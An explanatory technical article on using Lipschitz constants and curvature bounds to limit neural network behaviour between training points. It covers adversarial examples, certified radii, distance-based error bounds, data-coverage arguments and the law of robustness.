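# Bounding the behaviour of neural networks between training points with Lipschitz constants and curvature

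## Why fitting the training data leaves the rest of the function open

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object. Engineers train it by collecting inputs whose correct outputs they know and adjusting the parameters until the network's outputs at those training points are close to the correct ones. People then use the network on inputs outside that collection.

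Two ideas from calculus describe the shape of the function between and around the training points. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Rudolf Lipschitz, a German mathematician who wrote down a condition of this kind in 1864 while studying Fourier series. A curvature bound limits how fast the slope of the function can change. If L is small, the value at one point limits the values at all nearby points. A curvature bound does the same once the slope at that point is also known, but ordinary training keeps neither number small.

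### Many functions through the same points

Suppose a network with one input and one output is trained on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, each with the correct output 1. The flat function f(x) = 1 has zero training error. So does a function that equals 1 everywhere except between x = 1.45 and x = 1.55, where it rises to 10 and falls back to 1.

The spike is easy for a network to produce. Most networks contain units that compute r(z) = max(0, z), known as rectified linear units or ReLUs, and three of them are enough:

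180·r(x − 1.45) − 360·r(x − 1.5) + 180·r(x − 1.55)

Add this to the flat function and the spike appears, with no effect at any of the four training points.

Engineers normally check a trained network on a test set, which consists of inputs with known outputs that they kept out of training. But a test set can miss a narrow spike. Ten test inputs drawn at random between 0 and 3 will all miss the spike about 71% of the time. A hundred will all miss it only about 3% of the time, but they would all miss a spike one hundredth as wide about 97% of the time. The gaps get much worse with more input variables. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. No test set covers this space, since even a box half as wide as the space in every direction fills only 1/2³⁰⁷² of it.

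A limit on the slope rules out the spike, whose sides have a slope of 180. If the Lipschitz constant were at most 1, the output at x = 1.5 would have to lie between 0.5 and 1.5, because the nearest training points are half a unit away.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows this in general. Suppose that a network architecture, meaning a fixed arrangement of layers with free parameters, can fit any m points exactly, and that the training set has fewer than m points. Then for any new input and any output, some setting of the parameters fits the training set perfectly and gives that output at the new input. This is because adding the new pair to the training set still leaves at most m points, which the architecture can fit exactly.

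Large networks usually have this freedom. As *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) points out, they tend to have far more parameters than training points, so infinitely many parameter settings generally fit the data exactly, and the numerical method used for training determines which one is found. Training must favour well-behaved functions to some degree, since trained networks mostly do well on test sets, but it does not do so reliably. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes training pipelines that could return many different predictors with similar average error and cannot distinguish between them. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) reports conditions under which standard vision networks consistently learn complicated non-linear functions, even though a linear one would fit the training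 and test data perfectly.

### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are the clearest sign that real networks have something like the spike. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows a picture of a panda that the network classifies correctly and an altered copy that it classifies incorrectly, though a person cannot tell the two apart.

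The early work was about computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied programs that detect malicious PDF files. They counted about 100 keywords in each file and trained support vector machines, an older method, and small neural networks on the counts. Then they altered malicious files step by step in whichever direction lowered the "malicious" score fastest. They only added keywords, since removing content can corrupt a PDF. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was nearly always enough to get a file past a linear support vector machine.

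The neural networks at first looked much harder to evade, because their score was almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes and the search stopped when it had no slope to follow. When Biggio and his co-authors added a term that pulled the search towards regions full of legitimate files, it no longer stalled and evasion became much more successful. Their explanation, which fits the one-dimensional picture well, is that fitting the training data hardly constrains the function where those data are sparse.

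Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same fragility in image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". For an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign that label to x + r, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. An exact search is too hard, but an approximate one succeeded on every image they tried, for all the networks they studied. Changes with an average distortion of only 0.0065 made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, switch its labels for photographs from the correct ones to "ostrich".

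In their experiments on handwritten digits, two small networks fitted the training images with 0% error and misclassified 1.64% and 1.54% of the test images, which is good by the usual standard. Yet changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel for one network and 0.065 for the other reduced accuracy *on the training images* to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in either network. Even when noise made the digits hardly readable, about half were still classified correctly.

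The regions where the network fails lie very close to the training points, but random sampling almost never lands in them, so the test error stays low. Szegedy and his co-authors suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability that lie near virtually every test image, though they said they did not deeply understand how often such pockets occur.

Some of the pockets recur across training runs, even when the training data differ. Szegedy's group trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data and used the first to make adversarial examples. These raised the second network's error to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the changes to size 0.1 raised the error to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

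The problem also arises without an attacker. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday image edit, including JPEG compression and adjustments of brightness and contrast. These models turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use. The embeddings were generally not robust to the edits, and classifiers that relied on them became less accurate. Such edits are usually larger than adversarial changes, so this is a milder form of the problem.

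The natural remedy is to put adversarial examples into the training data, and Szegedy's group had already tried it. They kept a pool of fresh adversarial examples mixed into the training set and brought the test error of a small digit classifier below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with an ordinary penalty on large weights. The later and standard form of the idea, adversarial training, chooses the parameters that minimise

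the sum over training points (x, y) of max { loss(x + r, y) : ‖r‖ ≤ ε }

where the loss measures how wrong the output is and ε is the largest change allowed. In words, the engineer trains against the worst input within distance ε of each training point. The trouble is the "max". Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so a search supplies some bad input, which may not be the worst one. As Brau and colleagues explain, training then minimises a number that may lie below the true worst case, and it proves nothing about the inputs that the search missed. Many other defences have looked effective until someone improved the search.

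### One image, measured

Brau and colleagues also give an example of how steep an ordinary network can be. They took one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, and a ResNet-56, a common type of image classifier with 56 layers. They measured the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores, as they moved the image towards the nearest change of class. The margin fell from 10.2 at the original image to 0 within a distance of about 0.07.

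If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.07 spread evenly over the 3,072 values changes each by about 0.0013, a third of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The margin falls by an average of roughly 146 units per unit of distance.

The comparison was a 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. On the same image, its certified radius was about 0.24, meaning that the predicted class provably does not change within that distance of the image. A single image chosen to illustrate a point shows little about averages, but it is enough to show that a large margin alone is not evidence of robustness.

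### Slope and curvature, defined

The table defines the terms that the rest of the subject relies on. Here f is the network, or one of its outputs where a definition needs a single number, and x, u and v are inputs.

| Term | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | ‖z‖ = √(z₁² + … + zₙ²) | The size of a difference between two inputs or two outputs |
| Gradient | ∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ) | The direction in which one output rises fastest; its norm is the slope in that direction |
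| Jacobian | J(x)ᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ | The gradients of all the outputs, stacked as the rows of a matrix |
| Hessian | H(x)ᵢⱼ = ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ | How the gradient of one output changes as the input moves |
| Global Lipschitz constant | L = sup ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖ over all u ≠ v | The greatest factor by which the network can magnify a difference between inputs |
| Local Lipschitz constant | The same formula, with u and v confined to a stated region | The greatest magnification within that region, such as a ball around one image |
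| Curvature bound | ‖H(x)‖ ≤ M for every x | Over a distance d, the gradient cannot change by more than M·d |
| Margin | m(x) = highest score − second-highest score | How far the winning class is ahead |

"Sup" means the least upper bound, which you can usually read as "the largest value". The norm of a matrix, as in ‖H(x)‖, is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The norm of a vector here is the Euclidean norm, its straight-line length. Other vector norms, such as the largest change in any one pixel, each give their own Lipschitz constant.

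Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that, for a differentiable function with one output, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm on any region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. This is because the function's change between two points is the sum of the small changes along the line joining them, and none of these can exceed the largest gradient norm times the length of the step. For a function with several outputs, the spectral norm of the Jacobian replaces the gradient norm.

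The local constant cannot exceed the global one and may be far smaller. The function x² has no finite global Lipschitz constant, because its slope, 2x, grows without limit, but its local constant between −1 and 1 is 2.

Curvature is a separate matter from slope, and a small value of one does not imply a small value of the other. Consider

f(x) = sin(10x)/10

The function f(x) = sin(10x)/10 has slope cos(10x), which never exceeds 1 in size, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its second derivative is −10·sin(10x), which reaches 10 in size. The graph ripples between −0.1 and 0.1, and its slope swings from 1 to −1 over a distance of about 0.31. The function sin(1000x)/1000 also has slope at most 1, but its curvature reaches 1,000. By contrast, the straight line f(x) = 100x has slope 100 and no curvature.

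The ripple also shows what went wrong with the flat regions in the PDF detectors. Its slope is 0 at x = π/20 and −1 only 0.16 further on. A gradient measured at one point is weak evidence about the function nearby unless something limits how fast the gradient can change.

### The first layer-by-layer bound

Szegedy's group connected adversarial examples with Lipschitz constants in 2013. A network is a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. If the first layer can magnify the difference between two inputs by at most 3 and the second by at most 4, together they can magnify it by at most 12. Multiplying the constants of all the layers therefore gives an upper bound on the network's constant, called a Lipschitz bound. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies ReLUs, the spectral norm of the matrix bounds the layer's constant, because a ReLU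 never enlarges a difference.

Szegedy and colleagues computed Lipschitz bounds for the eight main layers of AlexNet and got values between 2.75 and 11. Their product, excluding the network's normalisation layers, is about 790,000. This is only an upper bound, and the true constant may be far lower. They stressed that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, but a small enough bound guarantees that there are none within a given distance of an input. They proposed penalising each layer's bound during training.

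The ResNet-56 measurement gives a lower bound on that network's Lipschitz constant L. When an input moves, the top score can fall while the runner-up rises, so the margin can shrink by up to √2·L per unit of distance. A fall of 146 per unit therefore means that L is at least about 103. Measurements like this can only raise the lower bound, since the network may be steeper somewhere nobody has tested. A guarantee needs a low, proven upper bound on L.

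Every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training does not compute the constant or constrain it to be small. The practical questions are how to obtain a small bound for a network that still performs its task, and what such a bound, once proven, guarantees about untested inputs.

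## Deciding what the bound should guarantee

A proven upper bound L on a Lipschitz constant can support three guarantees about an untested input x. It can limit the values a function may take at x, given its values at the training points. It can show that a classifier's answer stays the same when x changes a little. And it can limit how far the network's output at x is from the correct output. Only this third guarantee concerns correctness, and it needs an assumption about the world as well as facts about the network.

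### The range of possible values

Let the training inputs be x₁, …, x_N, and let yᵢ be the value of a function f at xᵢ. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant, f(x) differs from yᵢ by at most L·‖x − xᵢ‖. Each training point therefore gives an upper and a lower limit on f(x). All of these limits hold at once, so the tightest ones count:

max over i of (yᵢ − L·‖x − xᵢ‖) ≤ f(x) ≤ min over i of (yᵢ + L·‖x − xᵢ‖)

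The left and right sides, as functions of x, are the lower and upper envelopes of the data. They are named after Edward McShane and Hassler Whitney, who both published work in 1934 on extending functions.

Nobody can narrow this range without further information, because each envelope is itself an L-Lipschitz function through the data. In one dimension, each training point is the bottom of a V with sides of slope L, and the upper envelope follows the lowest V at each input. Switching between Vs never makes the envelope steeper than L, and it passes through every training point as long as no line joining two of them is steeper than L. If one is, no L-Lipschitz function fits the data.

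If two training points, at x = 0 and x = 1, both have value 0, the upper envelope between them is a tent of height L·min(x, 1 − x), and the lower envelope mirrors it. The midpoint is 0.5 away from each training point, so the value there lies within 2 of zero if L = 4 and within 0.5 if L = 1. Limiting curvature as well would round off the peak of the tent and narrow the range further. The range keeps widening beyond the data, and at x = 3, with L = 1, the value may be anything from −2 to 2.

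The labels matter too. If the value at x = 1 changes from 0 to 1 and L stays at 1, the function must climb at its maximum slope all the way between the points. The two envelopes then coincide, leaving the straight line as the only possible function. *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* (2026) uses the gap between the envelopes to measure how strongly the data fix the value at a given point.

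This guarantee covers infinitely many inputs at once, which running the network at individual points cannot do. Everywhere within distance r of a training point, the output stays within L·r of its value at that point. The guarantee also implies that if two networks fit the training data exactly and have Lipschitz constants of at most L, their outputs at x differ by no more than the gap between the envelopes.

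The midpoint between the envelopes can serve as the prediction. It has the smallest worst-case error, because a true function with the same L is never more than half the gap away. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) gives an explicit formula for this midpoint and shows that, for suitable norms, a ReLU network can compute it exactly, with weights taken from the data and no training.

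Real labels are noisy, and any function that passes exactly through them copies their errors. If the noise is Gaussian, the largest copied error grows without limit as the training set grows. So Hong and colleagues split the data into two parts, replace each label in one part with an average of the labels of nearby points in the other, and then draw the envelopes.

### A stable prediction

People usually care more about which class a classifier scores highest than about the exact scores. Suppose class c has the highest score at x, and the input then moves to x + r. The vector of scores changes by Δ, and the Lipschitz bound ensures that ‖Δ‖ ≤ L·‖r‖.

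For a given length of Δ, the worst case is that the winner's score falls by some amount a, the runner-up's score rises by a, and no other score moves. The length of Δ is then √(a² + a²) = √2·a, while the winner's lead shrinks by 2a, which is √2 times that length. The lead over any rival therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·‖r‖. It started at the margin m(x) or more, so the winner cannot change as long as

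‖r‖ < m(x) / (√2·L)

The right-hand side is the certified radius.

Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "fox". The margin is 2. If L = 4, the certified radius is 2/(1.414 × 4), or about 0.35. If L = 400, it is about 0.0035. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by a single step on the usual 256-level scale moves the image by 0.0039, so the second certificate, though valid, covers no other image that an ordinary file can store.

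The layer-by-layer bound for AlexNet is far worse, at about 790,000. The margin would have to exceed 4,000 for the certified radius to reach one such step. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not increase the radius, because both the margin and L would grow tenfold.

Brau and colleagues show that the factor √2 becomes 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, when the p-norm, (|z₁|ᵖ + … + |zₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), measures changes in both the inputs and the scores. The Euclidean norm has p = 2, which gives √2. For the maximum norm, which records only the largest change, the factor is 2, since the scores of the winner and the runner-up can each change by the full L·‖r‖.

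To compute a certified radius, you need only the network's scores at x and a proven L. You don't need the training data, the correct label, or any assumption about where x came from. A deployed system can therefore compute the radius for each input it receives by running the network once. But the radius guarantees only that the predicted label stays the same, so a network that is wrong at x gives the same wrong label everywhere within the radius.

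### Using the slope near one input

Using a single L for all inputs can make the bound needlessly loose. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them. The sharp changes determine its global Lipschitz constant, so a guarantee based on that constant is weaker even for inputs far from any of them.

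They use a local constant instead. For each rival class j, let Kⱼ(R) be the largest slope of the lead f_c − fⱼ anywhere within distance R of x. Their guarantee, for the Euclidean norm, is that the prediction does not change within the distance

α = max over R > 0 of min { R, min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − fⱼ(x)) / Kⱼ(R) }

As before, the fraction is the lead divided by the steepness. The √2 is no longer needed because Kⱼ measures the steepness of the lead directly. The inner R is there because Kⱼ(R) only covers slopes within distance R.

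A larger R extends the region where the slope limit holds, but it can also raise that limit. Suppose there is one rival, the lead is 2, and K(R) = 2 + 10R. With R = 0.1, the fraction is 2/3, but the guarantee extends only to 0.1 because the slope limit holds only that far. With R = 1, the region includes much steeper places, and the fraction falls to 2/12, or about 0.17. The guarantee extends furthest when R ≈ 0.36, where the fraction equals R.

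Hein and Andriushchenko tested this on networks with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained in four ways on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The radius guaranteed by the global constant was always smaller than the one guaranteed by the local constant. On average, it was between 0.21 and 0.69 times the local radius on MNIST, and between 0.13 and 0.24 times on CIFAR-10.

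The local constant is also harder to compute, because it requires proving a limit on the slope throughout a ball around each new input. Hein and Andriushchenko derived formulas for networks with one hidden layer and for kernel methods, which classify an input by comparing it with stored training points. They warned that the computation grows rapidly with more layers and left tight bounds for deep networks as a major open problem.

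Even for the simpler classifiers, the bounds were sometimes very loose. One kernel classifier had an average guaranteed radius of 0.037 on MNIST, while the smallest harmful changes that the search found averaged 2.39. The true average safe distance lies between these figures, which differ by a factor of about 65.

### A bound on the error

Neither guarantee so far compares the network with the truth. To do that, let g be the true function, which gives the correct output for every input. Let L_f be the Lipschitz constant of the network f, and L_g that of g. Take a new input x and call the nearest training point xᵢ. You can get from f(x) to g(x) in three steps:

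1. From f(x) to f(xᵢ), a change of at most L_f·‖x − xᵢ‖.
2. From f(xᵢ) to g(xᵢ), which is the network's error at that training point.
3. From g(xᵢ) to g(x), a change of at most L_g·‖x − xᵢ‖.

Adding them gives

error at x ≤ training error + (L_f + L_g) · distance to the nearest training point

If the labels are noisy, the largest possible label error has to go on the right as well.

In the earlier example with training points at 0 and 1, suppose the network fits both points exactly. If L_f = L_g = 1, the error at the midpoint is at most 1. If L_g is 4 instead, the bound rises to 2.5 even though the network has not changed.

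L_g is the least certain quantity in the bound. An engineer can measure the training error and the distance, and can in principle prove a limit on L_f from the network's weights, but g is unknown except at the training points. The steepest slope between any two of those points gives a lower limit on L_g. Any upper limit is an assumption, because g might be steeper where nobody sampled it. The assumption is sometimes well grounded, as when g describes a physical system with known limits. In classification it can be false, because g has no finite Lipschitz constant across a boundary where the correct label jumps from 0 to 1.

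### Error bounds that grow with distance

Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, designed a network around this kind of bound. They begin with the case in which f and g share a constant L, so that the bound is 2L times the distance to the nearest training point, plus the noise. Their network, K-DAREK, aims to tighten it and has two blocks:

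- The first block passes each input variable through its own small ReLU network. During training, the researchers rescale the weight matrices to keep the block's Lipschitz constant below a chosen value.
- The second block consists of splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. The researchers place the knots at selected training points, where they can measure the network's error directly.

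At a new input, the error bound is a classical limit on a polynomial's error between its knots, plus the distance from the knots multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of the two blocks. The method controls the slope of the first block but does not explicitly constrain the splines in the same way, which the paper lists as a limitation.

Such a bound can hold even where the prediction is wrong. One test of K-DAREK used five functions of one variable, each with a bump of height 10 added in the middle, and no training data between −3 and 3. None of the methods tested could reconstruct the bump, but K-DAREK's error bound contained the true function everywhere in the gap in all five cases. The uncertainty estimates from two statistical methods, SNGP and DUE, excluded the true value at 54% to 98% of the points there.

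K-DAREK achieved this with wide bounds, which averaged between 7 and 37 in the gap. The bounds from a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, also contained the true function in four of the five cases, with averages below 3. So the test is good evidence against SNGP and DUE but not against statistical methods in general.

Ataei and colleagues estimate L_g from the training data and also measured what happens when the estimate is too low. They used 10·cos(x), whose Lipschitz constant is 10, as the true function and added some noise.

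| Share of the estimated constant used | True value outside the bound | Average size of the bound | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% of test points | 8.98 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 6.6% | 2.32 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 44.5% | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The prediction error barely changed, so an engineer who watched only the accuracy would have had no warning that the guarantee had failed. The valid bound was about fifteen times the typical error.

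The researchers also used the bounds in a simulated car that had to avoid other cars. At the lowest level of acceleration noise, the collision rate was 1.1% with K-DAREK and 1.8% with their previous method. Each method had 450 runs, so this is roughly five collisions against eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing the flattest network that fits

de Oliveira, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on Lipschitz-Minimal Interpolation*, remove L_f from the error bound. Among all functions that fit the training data to within a tolerance ε, they choose one with the smallest Lipschitz constant. The argument is short. If ε is at least as large as the label noise, the true function g also fits the data to within ε. The chosen function has the smallest constant of all those that fit, so its constant cannot exceed L_g. Putting L_g in place of L_f gives

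error anywhere ≤ 2·(L_g·h + ε)

where h is the covering radius, the largest distance from any point of the input region to its nearest training point. You don't need to know L_g to choose the function, but you still need it to put a number on the guarantee.

Nobody can search through all functions in practice, but De Oliveira and colleagues prove that a large enough network can come arbitrarily close to the smallest Lipschitz constant. They train a network built from layers that cannot magnify differences between inputs. An adjustable factor η scales the whole network, so η is a Lipschitz bound, and training makes it as small as it can while still fitting the data.

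They tried this on a system of three variables whose rate of change the network had to predict, with 527 training points and 10,000 test points. The steepest slope between any two training points was 4.33, so no function that fits the data exactly can have a smaller Lipschitz constant. An ordinary network fitted the training data to within 0.001, but its worst test error was 2.95. A search found slopes of at least 76 in that network. The constrained network had a proven Lipschitz bound of 5.37 and a worst test error of 0.34.

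However, ordinary networks trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, got most of the same gain in accuracy at one setting, where the worst test error fell to 0.36. That network fitted the training data much less closely and had no proven bound.

The guarantee is also much weaker than the observed performance. The input region has a volume of 320, so 527 balls need a radius of at least about 0.52 to cover it. Since both constants are at least 4.33, the error bound is at least about 4.5, which is thirteen times the worst observed error.

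### How much data the error bound needs

The previous problem had three input variables. To see what happens with more, we keep everything else favourable. Both constants are 1, the training error is zero, and we want an error of at most 0.1 everywhere in the unit cube, where every input variable runs from 0 to 1. We measure distance with the maximum norm.

The error bound is now twice the distance to the nearest training point, so every input must lie within 0.05 of one. In the maximum norm, the region within 0.05 of a training point is a cube with sides of length 0.1. In d dimensions, each of these cubes has volume 0.1ᵈ, so covering the unit cube takes at least 10ᵈ training points, and a regular grid of 10ᵈ points is enough.

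| Input variables (d) | Training points needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | 10⁷⁸⁴ |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 10³⁰⁷² |

Loosening the tolerance to 0.5 still requires 2ᵈ points, even though a function with constant 1 can vary by at most 1 over the whole cube. The Euclidean norm requires even more points, since a ball of radius 0.05 fits inside the small cube and leaves its corners uncovered.

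Collecting more data also tightens the bound only slowly. For training points drawn at random, de Oliveira and colleagues prove that the part of the bound that depends on distance falls at the rate (log N / N)^(1/d), where N is the number of points and d is the number of variables. At that rate, with 3,072 variables, a million times as much data would lower that part by less than half a percent.

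No method could give this guarantee with far less data than the proof uses. Suppose every training label is 0. The envelopes are then the distance to the nearest training point and minus that distance. Both have Lipschitz constant 1 and fit the data perfectly, so either could be the true function. Whatever a method predicts at x, it is wrong by at least that distance for one of the two. Every method therefore needs a training point within 0.1 of every input, which takes 5ᵈ points. To need fewer, you have to assume more about g than a Lipschitz constant.

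The certified radius does not depend on this count, because you compute it at the new input, however far away the training data are.

### Do new inputs lie between the training points?

Almost all of the cube consists of images that look like static, so the guarantee may not need to cover all of it. Covering only the region between the training points may not be enough, though. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, in one precise sense of "between", real inputs almost never lie there.

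Balestriero and colleagues define interpolation as the case where a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If the input lies outside the hull, they call it extrapolation. They cite a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull tends to 1 if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and to 0 if there are fewer. At d = 100 the threshold is about 11 trillion training points.

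Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. When they shrank the images or cropped them to their central pixels, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as they kept more pixels. They then repeated the test inside a trained image classifier, with between 10 and 30 of the 512 numbers that describe each image. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull with 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and only 1% with 30. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports test images outside the hull in a learned space of 64 dimensions.

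The number of training points needed to keep new points inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, even if the data occupy a lower-dimensional set within it. Real images may lie on or near such a set, a thin, curved surface in the space of all images, because the pixels of a photograph are determined by far fewer factors, such as the objects in it, their positions and the lighting. Balestriero and colleagues anticipated the standard objection that this structure reduces the number of points needed, and tested data on a single curve that winds through many dimensions. The number still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions.

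This answer is correct about the hull, but a Lipschitz guarantee does not depend on the hull. If the training points lie on a circle, a new point on the circle is never a weighted average of them, so by the hull definition every prediction there is an extrapolation. Yet if the circle has circumference 1 and the training set is 100 evenly spaced points, every point on the circle is within 0.005 of a training point, and the error bound works very well. Conversely, the midpoint between two distant training points lies inside the hull, but the error bound there may be useless.

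The hull is also uninformative when there are more input variables than training points. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the training points then all lie in a flat subspace, so a new point will almost surely fall outside the hull.

So the error bound does improve when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface. De Oliveira and colleagues note that their basic inequality holds at each point separately and therefore applies to such data, though they leave the details to future work. In Hong and colleagues' result, reaching an accuracy of ε takes roughly 1/ε^(s+2) training points, where s is a dimension of the set of possible inputs and can be much smaller than the number of variables. The exponent is s+2 because it takes about 1/εˢ locations to come close to every input, and about 1/ε² noisy labels near each location to average out the noise.

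Some evidence suggests that real images are less scattered than their number of pixels implies. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compares CIFAR-10 with a version whose pixel values have been randomly shuffled. Test images lie outside the convex hull of the training set in both cases, but the real ones lie much closer to it. An image can be close to the hull and still far from every training point, however, so this result does not provide the distance that the error bound uses.

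If the data filled a k-dimensional set similar in size to the unit cube, covering it would take about 10ᵏ training points, by the earlier calculation. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would not quite be enough for five dimensions, and a million evenly spread images could cover six. A 20-dimensional set would need 10²⁰.

Adversarial examples need not lie on the surface. If one lies a distance r from a real image, it is at most r further from the nearest training point than that image is, so the error bound grows by at most (L_f + L_g)·r. But L_f must then limit the network's slope in every direction, including those in which the training images never varied.

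## Checking whether the data and the model size permit a smooth fit

An engineer who wants a network with a small Lipschitz constant L can check the training data and the number of parameters before training. If two training points are close together but have very different outputs, every function that fits both is steep somewhere between them. A network with too few parameters may also be unable to fit noisy data smoothly, even when smooth functions through the data exist.

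### The steepest pair of training points

A function that fits the training points (xᵢ, yᵢ) exactly has to cover the difference between any two outputs within the distance between their inputs. Therefore

L ≥ max over i ≠ j of ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Some function always achieves this minimum. For a single output, the envelopes of the data achieve it. For several outputs, Kirszbraun's theorem guarantees that such a function exists when distances are measured in the Euclidean norm. Finding the steepest pair among 60,000 training points takes about 1.8 billion comparisons, which is feasible.

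In classification, the ratio depends on how you turn the labels into numbers, but the distance between the images does not. If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, balls of radius more than D/2 around them overlap. No classifier can be correct throughout both balls, because it would have to give each input in the overlap both labels.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures these distances in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which contains some of the ImageNet classes. It uses the maximum norm, so the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows half the training distance divided by ε, the perturbation size researchers usually test.

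| Images | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label | Half the training distance ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The SVHN training distance leaves out three of the 73,257 training images. Two were copies of the same image with different labels, which no function can fit, and the third was extremely noisy. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicated pairs and two very noisy images.

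The last column is always above 1, so the usual perturbations are too small to make one class overlap another. Yang and colleagues also describe a classifier that uses this separation. Let r be half the smallest distance between classes. The classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score. For a cat image in the dataset, the cat score is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the cat score is still the lowest. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, and each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, or about 9.4, in the maximum norm.

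The Euclidean distance between two images is never smaller than the maximum-norm distance, so CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are also at least 0.212 apart in the Euclidean norm. Suppose the correct output is a list of ten numbers, with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The lists for two different classes are √2 apart, so a function with L = √2/0.212, or about 6.7, can fit the training set exactly.

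This result is fairly weak for new images. The classifier above needs the distance to every possible image of a cat, but an engineer only has the cats in the training set. With only those, the classifier copies the label of the nearest training image, and a new photograph of a cat may well be nearest to a dog. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the classes may be closer together in a larger sample, but they argue that images that would bring them closer must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

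The separation is also a poor guide to choosing the size of training perturbations. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from training with perturbations less than a fifth of the size implied by the separation. On a two-dimensional problem, the best size was about twice the implied one.

Other kinds of data can fail the check. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found that five contained almost identical inputs with different labels, mostly because their input variables had been reduced to yes-or-no values. In the worst case, separating the classes required removing 32% of the examples. The other eight passed a lenient test, which accepted any r of at least 0.00001. If two points with labels 0 and 1 are 0.00002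 apart, L must be at least 50,000.

### The law of robustness

The function with the smallest L may be too complicated for a given network to represent. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate the smallest achievable L to the number of parameters, p. They consider n training points with d input variables and one output between −1 and 1, and make three assumptions:

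- **Label noise.** The input does not fully determine the output. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the output once you know the input.
- **Isoperimetry.** Any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average value on almost all inputs. Precisely, the probability that an L-Lipschitz function differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−d·t²/(2cL²)), for some constant c.
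- **Bounded parameters.** The parameters cannot be arbitrarily large, and a small change in them makes only a small change in the function.

Now suppose that the network's mean squared error on the training points is below the noise level by at least ε. Then, with high probability over the choice of training data,

L ≥ roughly ε·√(nd/p)

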